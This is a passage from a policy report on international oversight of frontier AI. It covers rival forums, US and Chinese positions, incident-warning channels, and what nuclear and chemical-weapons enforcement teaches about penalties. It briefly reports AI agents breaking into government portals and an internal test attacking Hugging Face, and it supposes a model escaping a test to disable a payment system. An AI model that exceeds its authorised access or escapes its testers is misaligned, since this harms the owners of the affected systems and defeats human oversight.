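The next day, the UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. Guterres closed it by calling on member states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI risk management framework that would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. Mottley went further. She said that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should buy a model only if it could cut the model off in an emergency.

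The summit produced a call for talks. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it. Guterres argued that only the UN has the legitimacy to lead, but admitted that institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, are poorly equipped for the shift of power to companies. UNESCO's experience shows how little universal agreement can achieve by itself. Roberts and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of the states that backed its recommendation had worked with it to implement the proposed policy tools.

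The **G7** has the opposite strengths. Its members are seven rich democracies, and in 2023 it produced a code of conduct for AI developers. G7 leaders met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral and other companies at their June 2026 summit in Evian, France. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body working closely with "the international democratic community". Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments not to splinter into separate regimes.

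Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that the proposal served the companies' interests, since one set of rules is cheaper to follow than many, but that governments should adopt it with changes. Under its version, governments and civil society would help write the standards, which would cover companies' market conduct as well as technical matters, and companies would have to comply. Brookings cites the Financial Action Task Force and the Basel Committee as G7 precedents, but the Basel Committee is decades older than the crisis that Brookings says led to it. This mistake makes a new standards body sound quicker to build than it would be.

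Hassabis's wording also leaves out China. The month before, OpenAI had mentioned China as a possible member of its own US-led body. A G7 standard could cover most of the leading developers, but it would not apply directly to Chinese ones, and US companies might resist strict rules that their Chinese competitors did not face.

The **Paris Call for AI Security** includes both governments and companies. French President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. He wants to make accepting its principles a condition of market access. That would give them some force, but it is so far a French proposal, and governments would need to write it into law. Unlike the G20, the call gives companies a formal place.

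**Pax Silica**, a US-led group concerned with the AI supply chain, comes closest to filling the gaps in the G20's membership. In mid-November, ten countries signed its San Francisco declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Anews reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow. Three of the places missing from the G20 have therefore signed, and a fourth may have joined. Taiwan is not among the ten signatories.

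But these countries came together to protect technology and reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers. The declaration sets up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security, but it does not oblige developers to have their models tested. The group also leaves out China, the supplier its members worry about most. Signing did not protect Singapore from American suspicion, and a new US licence requirement for chip exports to Singapore came the next day.

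Pax Silica could still help an oversight body, because its members could register chips and check who rents them. They might agree fairly quickly on how to do this, since they already share an interest in stopping diversion. But China would see such a registry as part of the export controls, so the registry would be a poor basis for an agreement that includes China.

| Forum | Members | Mandate | Results by early December 2026 |
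|---|---|---|---|
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Economic cooperation, with AI as one subject | Non-binding principles |
| UN scientific panel | Independent experts | Scientific advice | A brief on testing and capacity |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN member states | Discussion | First meeting, July 2026 |
| Bridgetown summit | Hosted by the UN and Barbados | AI safety | A call to begin talks on a risk framework |
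| G7 | Seven rich democracies, with the EU taking part | Set by its leaders | Code of conduct (2023), companies' offer on standards (2026) |
| Paris Call | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders | Principles on AI security | Signatures |
| Pax Silica | United States and nine partners, with more expected | Secure supply chains | Declaration and working groups |

No forum in the table includes both leading AI powers and the chip makers and also has a mandate to check anything. The UN has the broadest membership but lacks Taiwan. The United States and China, which account for most of the compute, have also opened a bilateral dialogue on AI, but it excludes all other countries.

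In *International AI Governance Framework*, Khasru, Gillwald and colleagues (2025) propose that the G7 and G20 build a common framework. Every G7 country already belongs to the G20, so this would not add any new governments. The G7 could prepare drafts for the G20 to amend, though China and Russia might object to starting from a text they did not help write.

### Linking the institutions that exist

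Roberts and colleagues think it is a mistake to search for a single best forum. They describe the present arrangements as a weak "regime complex", a set of institutions that deal with overlapping problems but mostly work separately. They would strengthen these institutions and the links between them before founding new ones.

They doubt that an "IAEA for AI" would work, partly because a central body's mandate is hard to change and AI changes quickly. They also point out that governments disagree about what counts as harm from AI, and that an agency covering all its uses would need powers no international body has ever had. Such an agency would be more exposed to capture by industry than the IAEA, because large companies have so much money at stake in its decisions. They think smaller new bodies, such as a scientific panel or a joint research laboratory, seem more realistic but could divide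 authority even further.

Part of this case is now out of date. The 2024 claim that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear technology is true of model weights and methods, but the supply of advanced chips depends on a handful of companies. The objection is also strongest against an agency for all of AI, while most recent proposals concern only frontier models.

Roberts and colleagues offer climate policy as a model to follow. After governments failed to reach a meaningful global agreement in Copenhagen in 2009, they relied less on central negotiations and encouraged action by states, cities and companies, with a scientific panel informing all of them. Roberts and colleagues concede that countries compete more over AI than over climate, and that governments and companies have broken climate promises. They still prefer a system in which work can continue in one forum when another is stuck.

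The events of 2026 give that argument some support. South Africa lost its place in the G20's meetings but could still endorse the Finnish-Norwegian call. Foreign ministers meeting in Atlanta failed to agree on security, but the UN and Barbados still held a summit on AI safety three weeks later. The drawback is that a company or government can choose the least demanding forum. Several AI standards bodies already compete, and small civil society groups cannot afford to take part in all of them.

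Better links between institutions would mean common targets, shared information, partnerships and a way to settle their conflicts. Roberts and colleagues give the highest priority to an expert body whose findings the other institutions can use. They suggest the OECD for this role in the meantime, because it is good at measuring and comparing national policies. Many governments see the OECD as a club of rich, mostly European countries, so the G20 could give it specific tasks and a broader mandate, as it did with international tax.

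They were unsure that the G20 would agree, given China's preference for the UN. The tax precedent also looks weaker now that the United States has won its exemption. But the UN's scientific panel, which did not exist when they wrote, makes the division of labour easier. The panel could assess the risks with the authority of a body that the General Assembly created, while the OECD compared how G20 members handle incidents and testing. Even with better coordination, neither could enter a data centre, and inspectors would still need permission from Washington or Beijing to reach most of the world's compute.

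## What do the United States, China and other governments want?

On 19 November 2026, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, President Trump vowed that the United States would not allow global regulation of AI. A day later, in Washington, he announced that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for it. The two statements can be reconciled, because most governments accept some oversight of AI but disagree about who should carry it out and which countries' developers it should cover.

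### The United States: no global regulator

At the Shenzhen summit, the yearly meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), Trump told the other leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Anews, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He said he did not want to destroy its "tremendous potential" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit*, 2026).

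At home, Trump's administration relies largely on promises from developers. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. All six companies are American, so the accord gives Washington no assurance about Chinese developers. An international system could still use the auditors if governments agreed on what they should check and who should see the results.

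The United States has the most to lose from common limits on AI, because most of the world's AI compute is there. A cap on training or a right for inspectors to enter data centres would mainly affect American companies.

Its best argument is that an institution founded too early would set lasting rules for a technology that nobody yet understands. Recent history partly supports this. The limit on training compute that experts proposed in 2023 would not cover the gains that models make by computing for longer before they answer. Institutions are also slow to correct their mistakes, as the IAEA was after its inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

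However, governments' limited understanding of AI is a better reason to postpone detailed limits than to postpone any agreement at all. Governments could tell one another when a model has broken into a bank's computer systems without understanding how the model works, and such reports would teach them something about the technology. They could also give an agreement an expiry date so that early mistakes would not become permanent.

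American policy is less settled than the APEC speech suggests. In late September, Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail, according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). Eight weeks later, he announced the guardrails with Xi. By then, technology outages had put him under pressure and led him to replace the White House cyber director, according to the NPR report *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (KJZZ, 2026). Voters from both parties had also shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unlimited growth in data centres.

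Trump's cabinet is also divided over China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling it American chips, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the administration on the AI dialogue with Beijing, is more hawkish.

### China: its own organisation, and access to chips

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). The signatories include Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, so at least three G20 members (China, Russia and Indonesia) are founders. WAICO will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Neither Gokce nor the Chinese state news agency gave a date for the agreement to take effect, and countries often need to ratify a treaty after signing it.

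Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) describes the agreement's aim as making AI beneficial, safe and fair for all humanity, and mentions no inspections, reporting duties or penalties. Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the Global South, and in Shanghai he mostly offered help with using AI. He promised developing countries 5,000 training and seminar places, and cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

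UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and described WAICO as a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi launched in 2023. He added that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI. China would agree with that as a criticism of Washington, but it could also apply to WAICO, which was proposed and is hosted by China, one of the two leading AI powers.

In November, Xi again asked for cooperation, urging Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, citing Xinhua, reports that the next day he told Trump their countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

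China's main grievance is US restrictions on advanced chips. Washington began tightening its controls in 2019, when it put the Chinese company Huawei on a trade blacklist, and extended them to advanced computing chips in 2022. In Shanghai, Xi objected to stretching the idea of national security in AI and to placing one country's security above others'. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures when Washington extended its licence rules to five more countries three days before the Shenzhen meeting, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

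China can reasonably object that information collected to verify an agreement could also be used to enforce export controls. A register of advanced chips would help inspectors find undeclared training runs, but it would also reveal to the United States which chips had reached Chinese companies against its wishes. China would then be supplying evidence that could be used to restrict its own access to chips. American officials could answer that these chips also have military uses, and that they cannot ignore diversion for the sake of an agreement that does not yet exist.

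The controls may be becoming less effective anyway. According to InfoCom, Nvidia said in its annual report that it was effectively shut out of China's data-centre market by the end of its 2026 financial year, and that its absence had helped competitors attract more customers and developers. Trump similarly said in November that China would make its own chips if America did not sell it any.

None of this shows that China would accept inspectors. Its ministers backed the Carolina Principles, which leave governance to each country, and Xi's reported remarks in November did not offer outsiders access to Chinese data centres. Whether China would accept limits on AI would depend largely on the terms. China has little reason to accept limits in nuclear talks while it has just over 600 warheads and the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to The Straits Times'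 *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). A freeze on each country's total compute would likewise keep China behind the United States. A cap on the largest training runs would restrict American companies first, so China might find it easier to accept.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi had already discussed AI at the White House on 25 September. They agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to the Chinese account, the two sides could continue a dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

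They also discussed a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but accounts differ on how far they got. Mills reported only an agreement to discuss the channel, while Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to establish it. In the same speech, he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two governments to compare how they test advanced models before release.

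A warning channel is useful because the victim of an AI attack may not know whether anyone ordered it. If a model escaped from a test in Shanghai and disabled a payment system in Chicago, American officials could mistake the accident for a Chinese attack and retaliate. A quick message from the Chinese authorities might prevent that, but only if they knew about the escape, were willing to admit it and were believed.

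One week after Bessent's speech, nobody had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If officials must report every attempted break-in, the important warnings will be hard to pick out, but if they wait until they are sure of the cause, the warning may come too late.

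The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced two more promises. China's account mentioned greater cooperation on AI and drug controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent then told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

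At the White House on 20 November, Trump also promised that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ. He did not explain what the guardrails would restrict or when the two governments would negotiate them. Until they negotiate, the announcement is evidence of little more than Trump's willingness to talk.

Trump's words "the two of us" help explain how he could reject global regulation one day and announce guardrails the next. In a bilateral agreement, no third country gets a vote on American companies, and China accepts the same limits. The G20 could still become involved later. Washington and Moscow drafted much of the NPT together before other states signed it, and other countries could likewise adopt a US–Chinese definition of a serious AI incident. But smaller countries were already uneasy about Trump, Xi and Putin meeting to settle matters without them,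 and they might resent being handed a finished text.

The dialogue also depends on a fragile relationship between the two countries. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and new tariffs or mineral export bans could interrupt the AI talks. Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, which would give them a chance to settle the details before the truce expires.

### The European Union

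The EU already has a binding law, the AI Act. It requires risk assessments and incident reports, and lets the European Commission request documents, evaluate a model and fine the developer. It also covers foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, so European officials do not need an international agreement to regulate OpenAI or DeepSeek.

European governments have other reasons to want international oversight of AI. The EU has little AI compute of its own and relies heavily on models from elsewhere. If other large economies adopted duties similar to the EU's, companies would have less reason to delay releasing models in Europe, and European developers would find it harder to complain that they alone face strict rules.

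Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission considers the Act sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, but she also wants governments to prepare for them together. The Act applies to models that companies put on the European market. It is less clear how far it covers a model that an American company runs only on its own premises. The July attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test of this kind. In such cases, the EU depends on the government of the country where the test takes place.

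The EU backed both the Finnish-Norwegian call for a new body and the Carolina Principles, which favour existing regulators. It seems willing to support either approach as long as EU law isn't weakened.

### India and Russia

At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for a global compact on AI. He wanted it to be based on effective human oversight, safety by design and transparency, with strict bans on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. He also favoured open-source technology over exclusive models.

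Modi's proposal to promote open models and ban harmful uses suits India, which has a huge number of AI users but little compute. Indian companies can use open models without approval from an American or Chinese supplier, and bans on harmful uses would protect Indian users without restraining many Indian developers. The two parts of the proposal conflict, though, because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards and use it for the purposes Modi wants to ban.

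The compact has made little progress in the G20. The texts from Chapel Hill set out aims but no bans. Meanwhile, India has moved closer to Washington on supply chains. It signed the Pax Silica declaration four days before Trump's APEC speech, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

Russia's sherpa, Denis Agafonov, told Sputnik that the G20 could be a suitable platform for discussing AI regulation. Russia has an interest in using this forum because it has the same say over a G20 text as the United States. It has no seat in the G7, and the US–Chinese guardrails would involve only "the two of us", even though Putin was also in Shenzhen and took part in the talks on nuclear risks.

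Russian presidential aide Maxim Oreshkin also signed the WAICO agreement, according to EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Russia's argument that all major powers should help write the rules is reasonable enough. It is much less clear what Russia would accept in return, since neither Agafonov's remarks nor the WAICO agreement commits it to any specific check on its own use of AI.

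### Countries that want access and protection

Most governments have no frontier AI developer to defend. They want chips, skills and models that work in their own languages. They also want someone to contact when a foreign model causes damage, which Barbados demanded at the Bridgetown summit. Richer countries are exposed too. According to Veja, OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal and several US government sites.

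China currently makes the more generous public offer, though the training places it offers are not a substitute for chips. Kazakhstan, which has a minister for AI and already hosts the IAEA's reserve of reactor fuel, is enthusiastic about WAICO. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said at the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading international institution.

Indonesia has worked with both China and the United States without fully satisfying either. It joined WAICO in July and, according to Lutnick, backed the American text in Chapel Hill, but the new chip licence rule still applied to it in November. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, so an American company's data centre in Jakarta could get chips more easily than an Indonesian company's.

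Trump said on 20 November that he would not let US companies build data centres abroad. He gave no details, and a full ban would clash with that exemption and with the large OpenAI and Oracle project in Abu Dhabi. If he imposed one, more countries would have to rely entirely on computers in the United States for frontier AI.

These countries can fairly argue that they bear risks from technology they had no part in building. But they have less to bargain with than they had over nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow greatly valued promises from other states never to build nuclear weapons, whereas a promise by Laos not to train a frontier model has almost no value. Poorer countries would have to bargain with markets, electricity, minerals or votes in the UN, and the countries with most of these would get the best terms.

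### Do countries with leading developers always oppose oversight?

The behaviour of the United States and China only partly fits the common belief that governments protect their national champions from any oversight. Neither country signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, which is consistent with that belief. But the US government, despite opposing regulation, tests unreleased American models and for a time kept them from British testers. China has founded an international organisation for AI, WAICO, although its stated aims do not include checks on governments or companies.

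Hosting OpenAI and Google does not by itself determine American policy. Both companies were based in the United States under Presidents Biden and Trump, but Biden required developers to report very large training runs and Trump dropped the requirement.

Smaller AI producers are also counterexamples. France, home of the developer Mistral, applies the EU's AI Act and launched the Paris Call for AI Security. South Korea's own AI law has been in force since January 2026. These governments may accept rules more readily because their companies are behind and the rules would slow the leading companies most. That explanation fits Britain less well, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters there and Britain's institute has been testing models since 2023.

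Governments that host no leading AI developer do not necessarily support oversight either. Of the G20's 17 other member countries, 12 had not signed the Finnish-Norwegian call at its launch, including India, Indonesia, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. A missing signature is weak evidence of opposition, since some governments may have been unwilling to offend Washington and others may not have been asked in time. Still, if a government's position depended only on whether it hosts a leading developer, more of the 17 should have signed.

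Governments with leading AI developers tend to resist outside control over their own companies, especially if a rival's companies might escape it. They are more willing to accept checks that they run themselves or that apply equally to the rival.

### Where the positions overlap

So far, governments have taken similar public positions only on narrow issues, and few of their promises are binding. None of the promises in the table would require a country to admit foreign inspectors.

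| Matter | Support so far | What governments have not settled |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about serious incidents | United States and China, through their planned channel. EU law requires developers to report incidents. | Which incidents count, how quickly to report them, and whether other countries hear of them |
| Methods for testing models | Bessent expects an exchange with China. G20 ministers encouraged work on measuring AI. | Whether governments would share results as well as methods |
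| Human control | Trump and Xi on military decisions, by Bessent's account. Modi on human oversight generally. | What a human must be able to see and stop |
| Criminal misuse | China, in its account of the September talks. India, in Modi's compact. | Which uses to ban beyond those already illegal |

Human control is the easiest commitment to endorse but probably the hardest to check, because outsiders could not tell from a declaration whether an officer had time to think before approving a target. Even an officer who approves a computer's suggestion after two seconds is technically involved in the decision.

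Incident warnings are more promising because every government benefits from receiving them, whatever it thinks about regulation. Rival governments have quickly agreed to share such warnings before, for nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union took days to admit that anything serious had happened, while radioactive material drifted across Europe. By September, governments had negotiated a convention on early notification, and it took effect in October. It requires states to report any accident that could spread significant radiation across a border, either directly to the affected countries or through the IAEA. Both superpowers joined, partly because reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

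An AI version could similarly cover attacks and escapes that might affect another country, and exclude military systems. It would be harder to apply because detectors abroad pick up radiation even if the government responsible admits nothing, while a country attacked by a model may not be able to trace the attack. Developers would also first have to tell governments about the incident. The EU's law already requires this for the most capable models, but the White House accord gives the US government no legal power to demand it.

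## What would happen to a country or company that broke the rules?

The IAEA has found several governments in breach of their nuclear commitments. The consequences depended largely on whether the violator had an ally with a veto in the UN Security Council. A G20 framework for AI would have no such council to enforce it, so any penalty would have to come from the governments that control licences, markets and chips.

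### From the inspectors to the Security Council

When IAEA inspectors cannot resolve a problem, the agency's director general reports it to the Board of Governors. The Board can find the state in *non-compliance* with its safeguards agreement, tell it to fix the problem and report it to the UN Security Council. The report can come long after the finding. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 but did not pass the separate resolution reporting it to the Council until 9 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

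The IAEA can do little to a violator by itself. Under its Statute, the Board can withdraw technical assistance, and the General Conference can suspend a state's membership rights if the Board recommends it. The UN Security Council can order every UN member to apply sanctions and can authorise force, but it needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom or France. These five permanent members can therefore block the punishment of their allies. They are also the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, which allows them to limit inspections on their own territory.

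### North Korea and Syria

In 1992, samples taken by inspectors in North Korea showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused a special inspection, and the IAEA Board reported it to the Security Council in April 1993. The Council only asked it to cooperate. The United States then negotiated a freeze, which collapsed in 2002, and North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. The Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, after the first North Korean nuclear test and more than 13 years after the Board's report. North Korea has since carried out five more tests.

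Monitoring those sanctions also depended on the permanent members. In March 2024, Russia, one of those members, vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that had tracked violations for 14 years. Britain has accused Russia of using North Korean missiles in Ukraine, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). If that is true, Russia ended the panel's investigation of a country that was supplying it with weapons. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, later set up their own monitoring team, which can publish evidence but has no UN mandate.

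Inspectors missed a reactor that Syria secretly built in Deir Ezzor despite having a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Israel discovered the reactor and bombed it in September 2007. Syria razed the site and never answered the agency's questions satisfactorily, according to Cadena 3's *Siria intentó desarrollar un reactor nuclear durante el gobierno de Bashar Assad*. The Board found Syria in non-compliance in 2011 and reported it to the Security Council. Russia and China had voted against the Board's resolution, and the Council took no action over the reactor.

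The case progressed again only after Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024. The new government invited inspectors, and in August 2026, nearly 19 years after the bombing, they verified about 73 tonnes of uranium metal at a site Syria had declared only the month before. They also confirmed the agency's earlier view of the reactor, a fuel factory and a fuel store. The uranium is now under safeguards, and EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) welcomes Syria's cooperation. The change of government led to this cooperation, which the threat of penalties had failed to secure.

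### Iran

Iran's case shows what the Security Council can do when its permanent members agree. Opposition activists exposed secret nuclear sites in 2002, inspectors investigated, and the Board reported Iran to the Council in 2006. Russia and China voted for several rounds of sanctions. In 2015, Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment and far more inspection in return for sanctions relief.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year. A penalty deters a country only if the country can avoid it by complying, and Iran had evidence that it could not.

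The 2015 deal also prevented any country from using its veto to protect Iran from renewed UN sanctions. If a party complained that Iran had broken its promises, the sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

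Russia and China replied that the procedure had been invalid and that the sanctions no longer existed. On 17 September 2026, they vetoed a one-year extension for the expert panel on Iran, although 11 of the Council's 15 members supported it. The National reported that the committee overseeing the sanctions had no chair and could not work. Western governments consider the sanctions still binding, but Russia and China, two of the world's largest economies, do not recognise them.

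The snapback also set back inspections. Iran and the IAEA had agreed in Cairo in early September 2025 to resume full inspections, but the agreement stalled after the three European governments triggered the return of sanctions, according to Qazinform's *IAEA urges wider access in Iran as Tehran rejects new resolution*.

By far the heaviest penalties came from outside the UN. Israel attacked Iran the day after the Board's finding in June 2025, and the United States joined the attack. The two countries went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. The United States launched new strikes on 7 November and was still blockading Iranian ports on 4 December, with no peace agreement in sight, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*.

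The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants, but they also left inspectors knowing less about its enriched uranium. Before June 2025, the IAEA put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kg, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency believes that over 200 kg of the enriched uranium is still at one site but cannot verify this.

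Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but have not entered the bombed sites since the attacks. In November, the agency reported that it was "not able to conclude" that Iran had diverted no declared material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Two days later, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ends for good. He suspected the agency wanted to learn how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

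Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran blames the attacks for its non-compliance. The attacks help explain why Iran has shut inspectors out since then, but not the finding of 12 June 2025, which came before them and concerned uranium traces that Iran had failed to account for over several years.

Iran has also warned Western governments against turning the IAEA into a tool of war. Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* reports that the current war, like the one in 2025, began a day after the agency published a finding or report on Iran. The timing does not prove that the agency's work caused either war, since operations on that scale take weeks to prepare. But a government deciding whether to admit inspectors will notice the pattern.

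The Board's report to the Security Council in September 2026 has changed little so far. The day after the Board's vote, Russia's envoy told the Council that Moscow would not let sanctions on Iran return "under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the Board's move "an exercise in futility", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

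### Russia and chemical weapons

An agreement on AI would have to deal with violations by the United States or China, which can both veto UN Security Council resolutions. North Korea and Iran have no veto, so their cases are poor guides. The treatment of Russia by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is a closer precedent, because Russia also has a veto.

The OPCW has stronger formal inspection powers than the IAEA. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of another member at about 12 hours' notice, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's Executive Council vote against it. Yet in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member requested one. Governments may have feared that the accused state would request one in return, or that inspectors would find nothing and clear a guilty state.

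The US government concluded in 2024 that Russia had attacked Ukrainian soldiers with chemical weapons. That November, the OPCW confirmed that samples from the front line contained CS, a riot-control gas that the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids as a weapon of war, but did not establish who had used it. Wasil noted the same month that the OPCW had not officially investigated Russia's alleged violations.

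The United States imposed sanctions on its own authority. Russia had already lost its seat on the Executive Council in a 2023 election, which reduced its influence but did not constrain its army. The evidence was incomplete and the response was weak, but better evidence would probably not have changed the response much.

### When does a penalty deter?

A government or company that weighs only gains and losses will comply when:

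*gain from cheating < chance of detection × penalty*

Suppose cheating is worth 10 to a government and the penalty would be a loss of 20. If the chance of detection is 30%, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 20 = 6, so the government gains by cheating. At 60%, the expected penalty is 12, so the government does better to comply. The break-even point is 50%.

This assumes that a penalty always follows detection, which was not true in any of the nuclear cases. The expected penalty also has to be multiplied by the chance that somebody imposes it:

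| Chance of detection | Chance that a penalty follows | Expected penalty | Enough to deter a gain of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 6 | No |
| 60% | 100% | 12 | Yes |
| 60% | 50% | 6 | No |
| 100% | 50% | 10 | No, it only equals the gain |

Perfect inspection is not enough if a violator has an even chance of escaping punishment. Spending more on sensors and inspectors would not solve this problem, because punishment depends on the Security Council, or on whatever body takes its place for AI.

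Early detection, on the other hand, helps more than the simple formula suggests. The formula lets the cheater keep the gain even when caught. If inspectors catch the violation in time to stop it, the cheater gains only when they miss it, and will comply when:

*(1 − chance of detection) × gain < chance of detection × penalty*

Suppose a violator gains 10 from breaking a rule and faces a certain penalty of 20 if caught. If the violator keeps the gain even when caught, the expected penalty outweighs it only when the chance of detection is above 50%. If the violator loses the gain when caught, that threshold falls to about 33%. For AI, this favours checks before and during a training run over checks on the finished model, because an inspector can still stop the run but cannot recall weights that someone has copied.

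The formula's most worrying omission is that cheating could make the violator too strong to punish. A government that secretly trained an AI system far ahead of any rival's might use it to resist sanctions or disable other countries' defences, and no later penalty could undo its lead. North Korea offers a limited parallel, since attacking it became much more dangerous once it had nuclear weapons. Experts disagree about whether AI could ever give one country such a lead, or for how long. But a government that believed it could would value the gain at far more than 10, and no realistic penalty would be large enough to deter it.

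Governments also cheat out of fear. A government that suspects its rival of a secret training run may start its own, even if it would prefer that neither had one. A larger penalty does little to reduce that fear, but good evidence that the rival is complying might remove it.

Accidents do not fit the formula either. OpenAI attacked Hugging Face by accident in July, so nobody at OpenAI weighed the gain against a penalty. The threat of a fine could still persuade a company to spend more on securing its tests.

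### Penalties that a G20 framework could use

The G20 cannot impose fines, issue licenses or block shipments, but its members can do all three at home or at their borders, and could agree to do them together. The table sets out the main options.

| Penalty | Who controls it | Whom it could hurt | Against the United States | Against China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences and fines | National governments, and the EU for its own market | Companies with staff, assets or sales in the country | Only if Washington acts against American companies, or others fine them for sales abroad | Beijing can punish Chinese companies, but outsiders have little hold on them |
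| Market access | Each importing government, or the EU | Companies that need foreign customers | Some effect on companies, with a high risk of retaliation | Little effect on companies that sell mainly at home |
| Chip supply | Mainly the United States, with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Countries that import advanced chips | Almost none | Limited, because export controls already apply |
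| Public listing | Whichever body publishes the list | Smaller countries, and companies that need investors or insurers | Mostly embarrassment | Mostly embarrassment |

**Licences and fines** are the easiest penalties to apply because they need no foreign cooperation. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of being caught and fined the full amount, the expected cost is €750 million. That would deter it from skipping a safety test to save €100 million, but not if it expected to earn €2 billion by releasing its model ahead of a competitor.

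Losing a licence could cost a company much more than a fine, but only a government that requires licences can withdraw one. Belfield goes further and argues that governments should halt large training runs that break the rules, and punish the developers and data centres responsible in proportion to their blame. A halt takes away what the company would gain from the run, so it works even where a fine would be too small.

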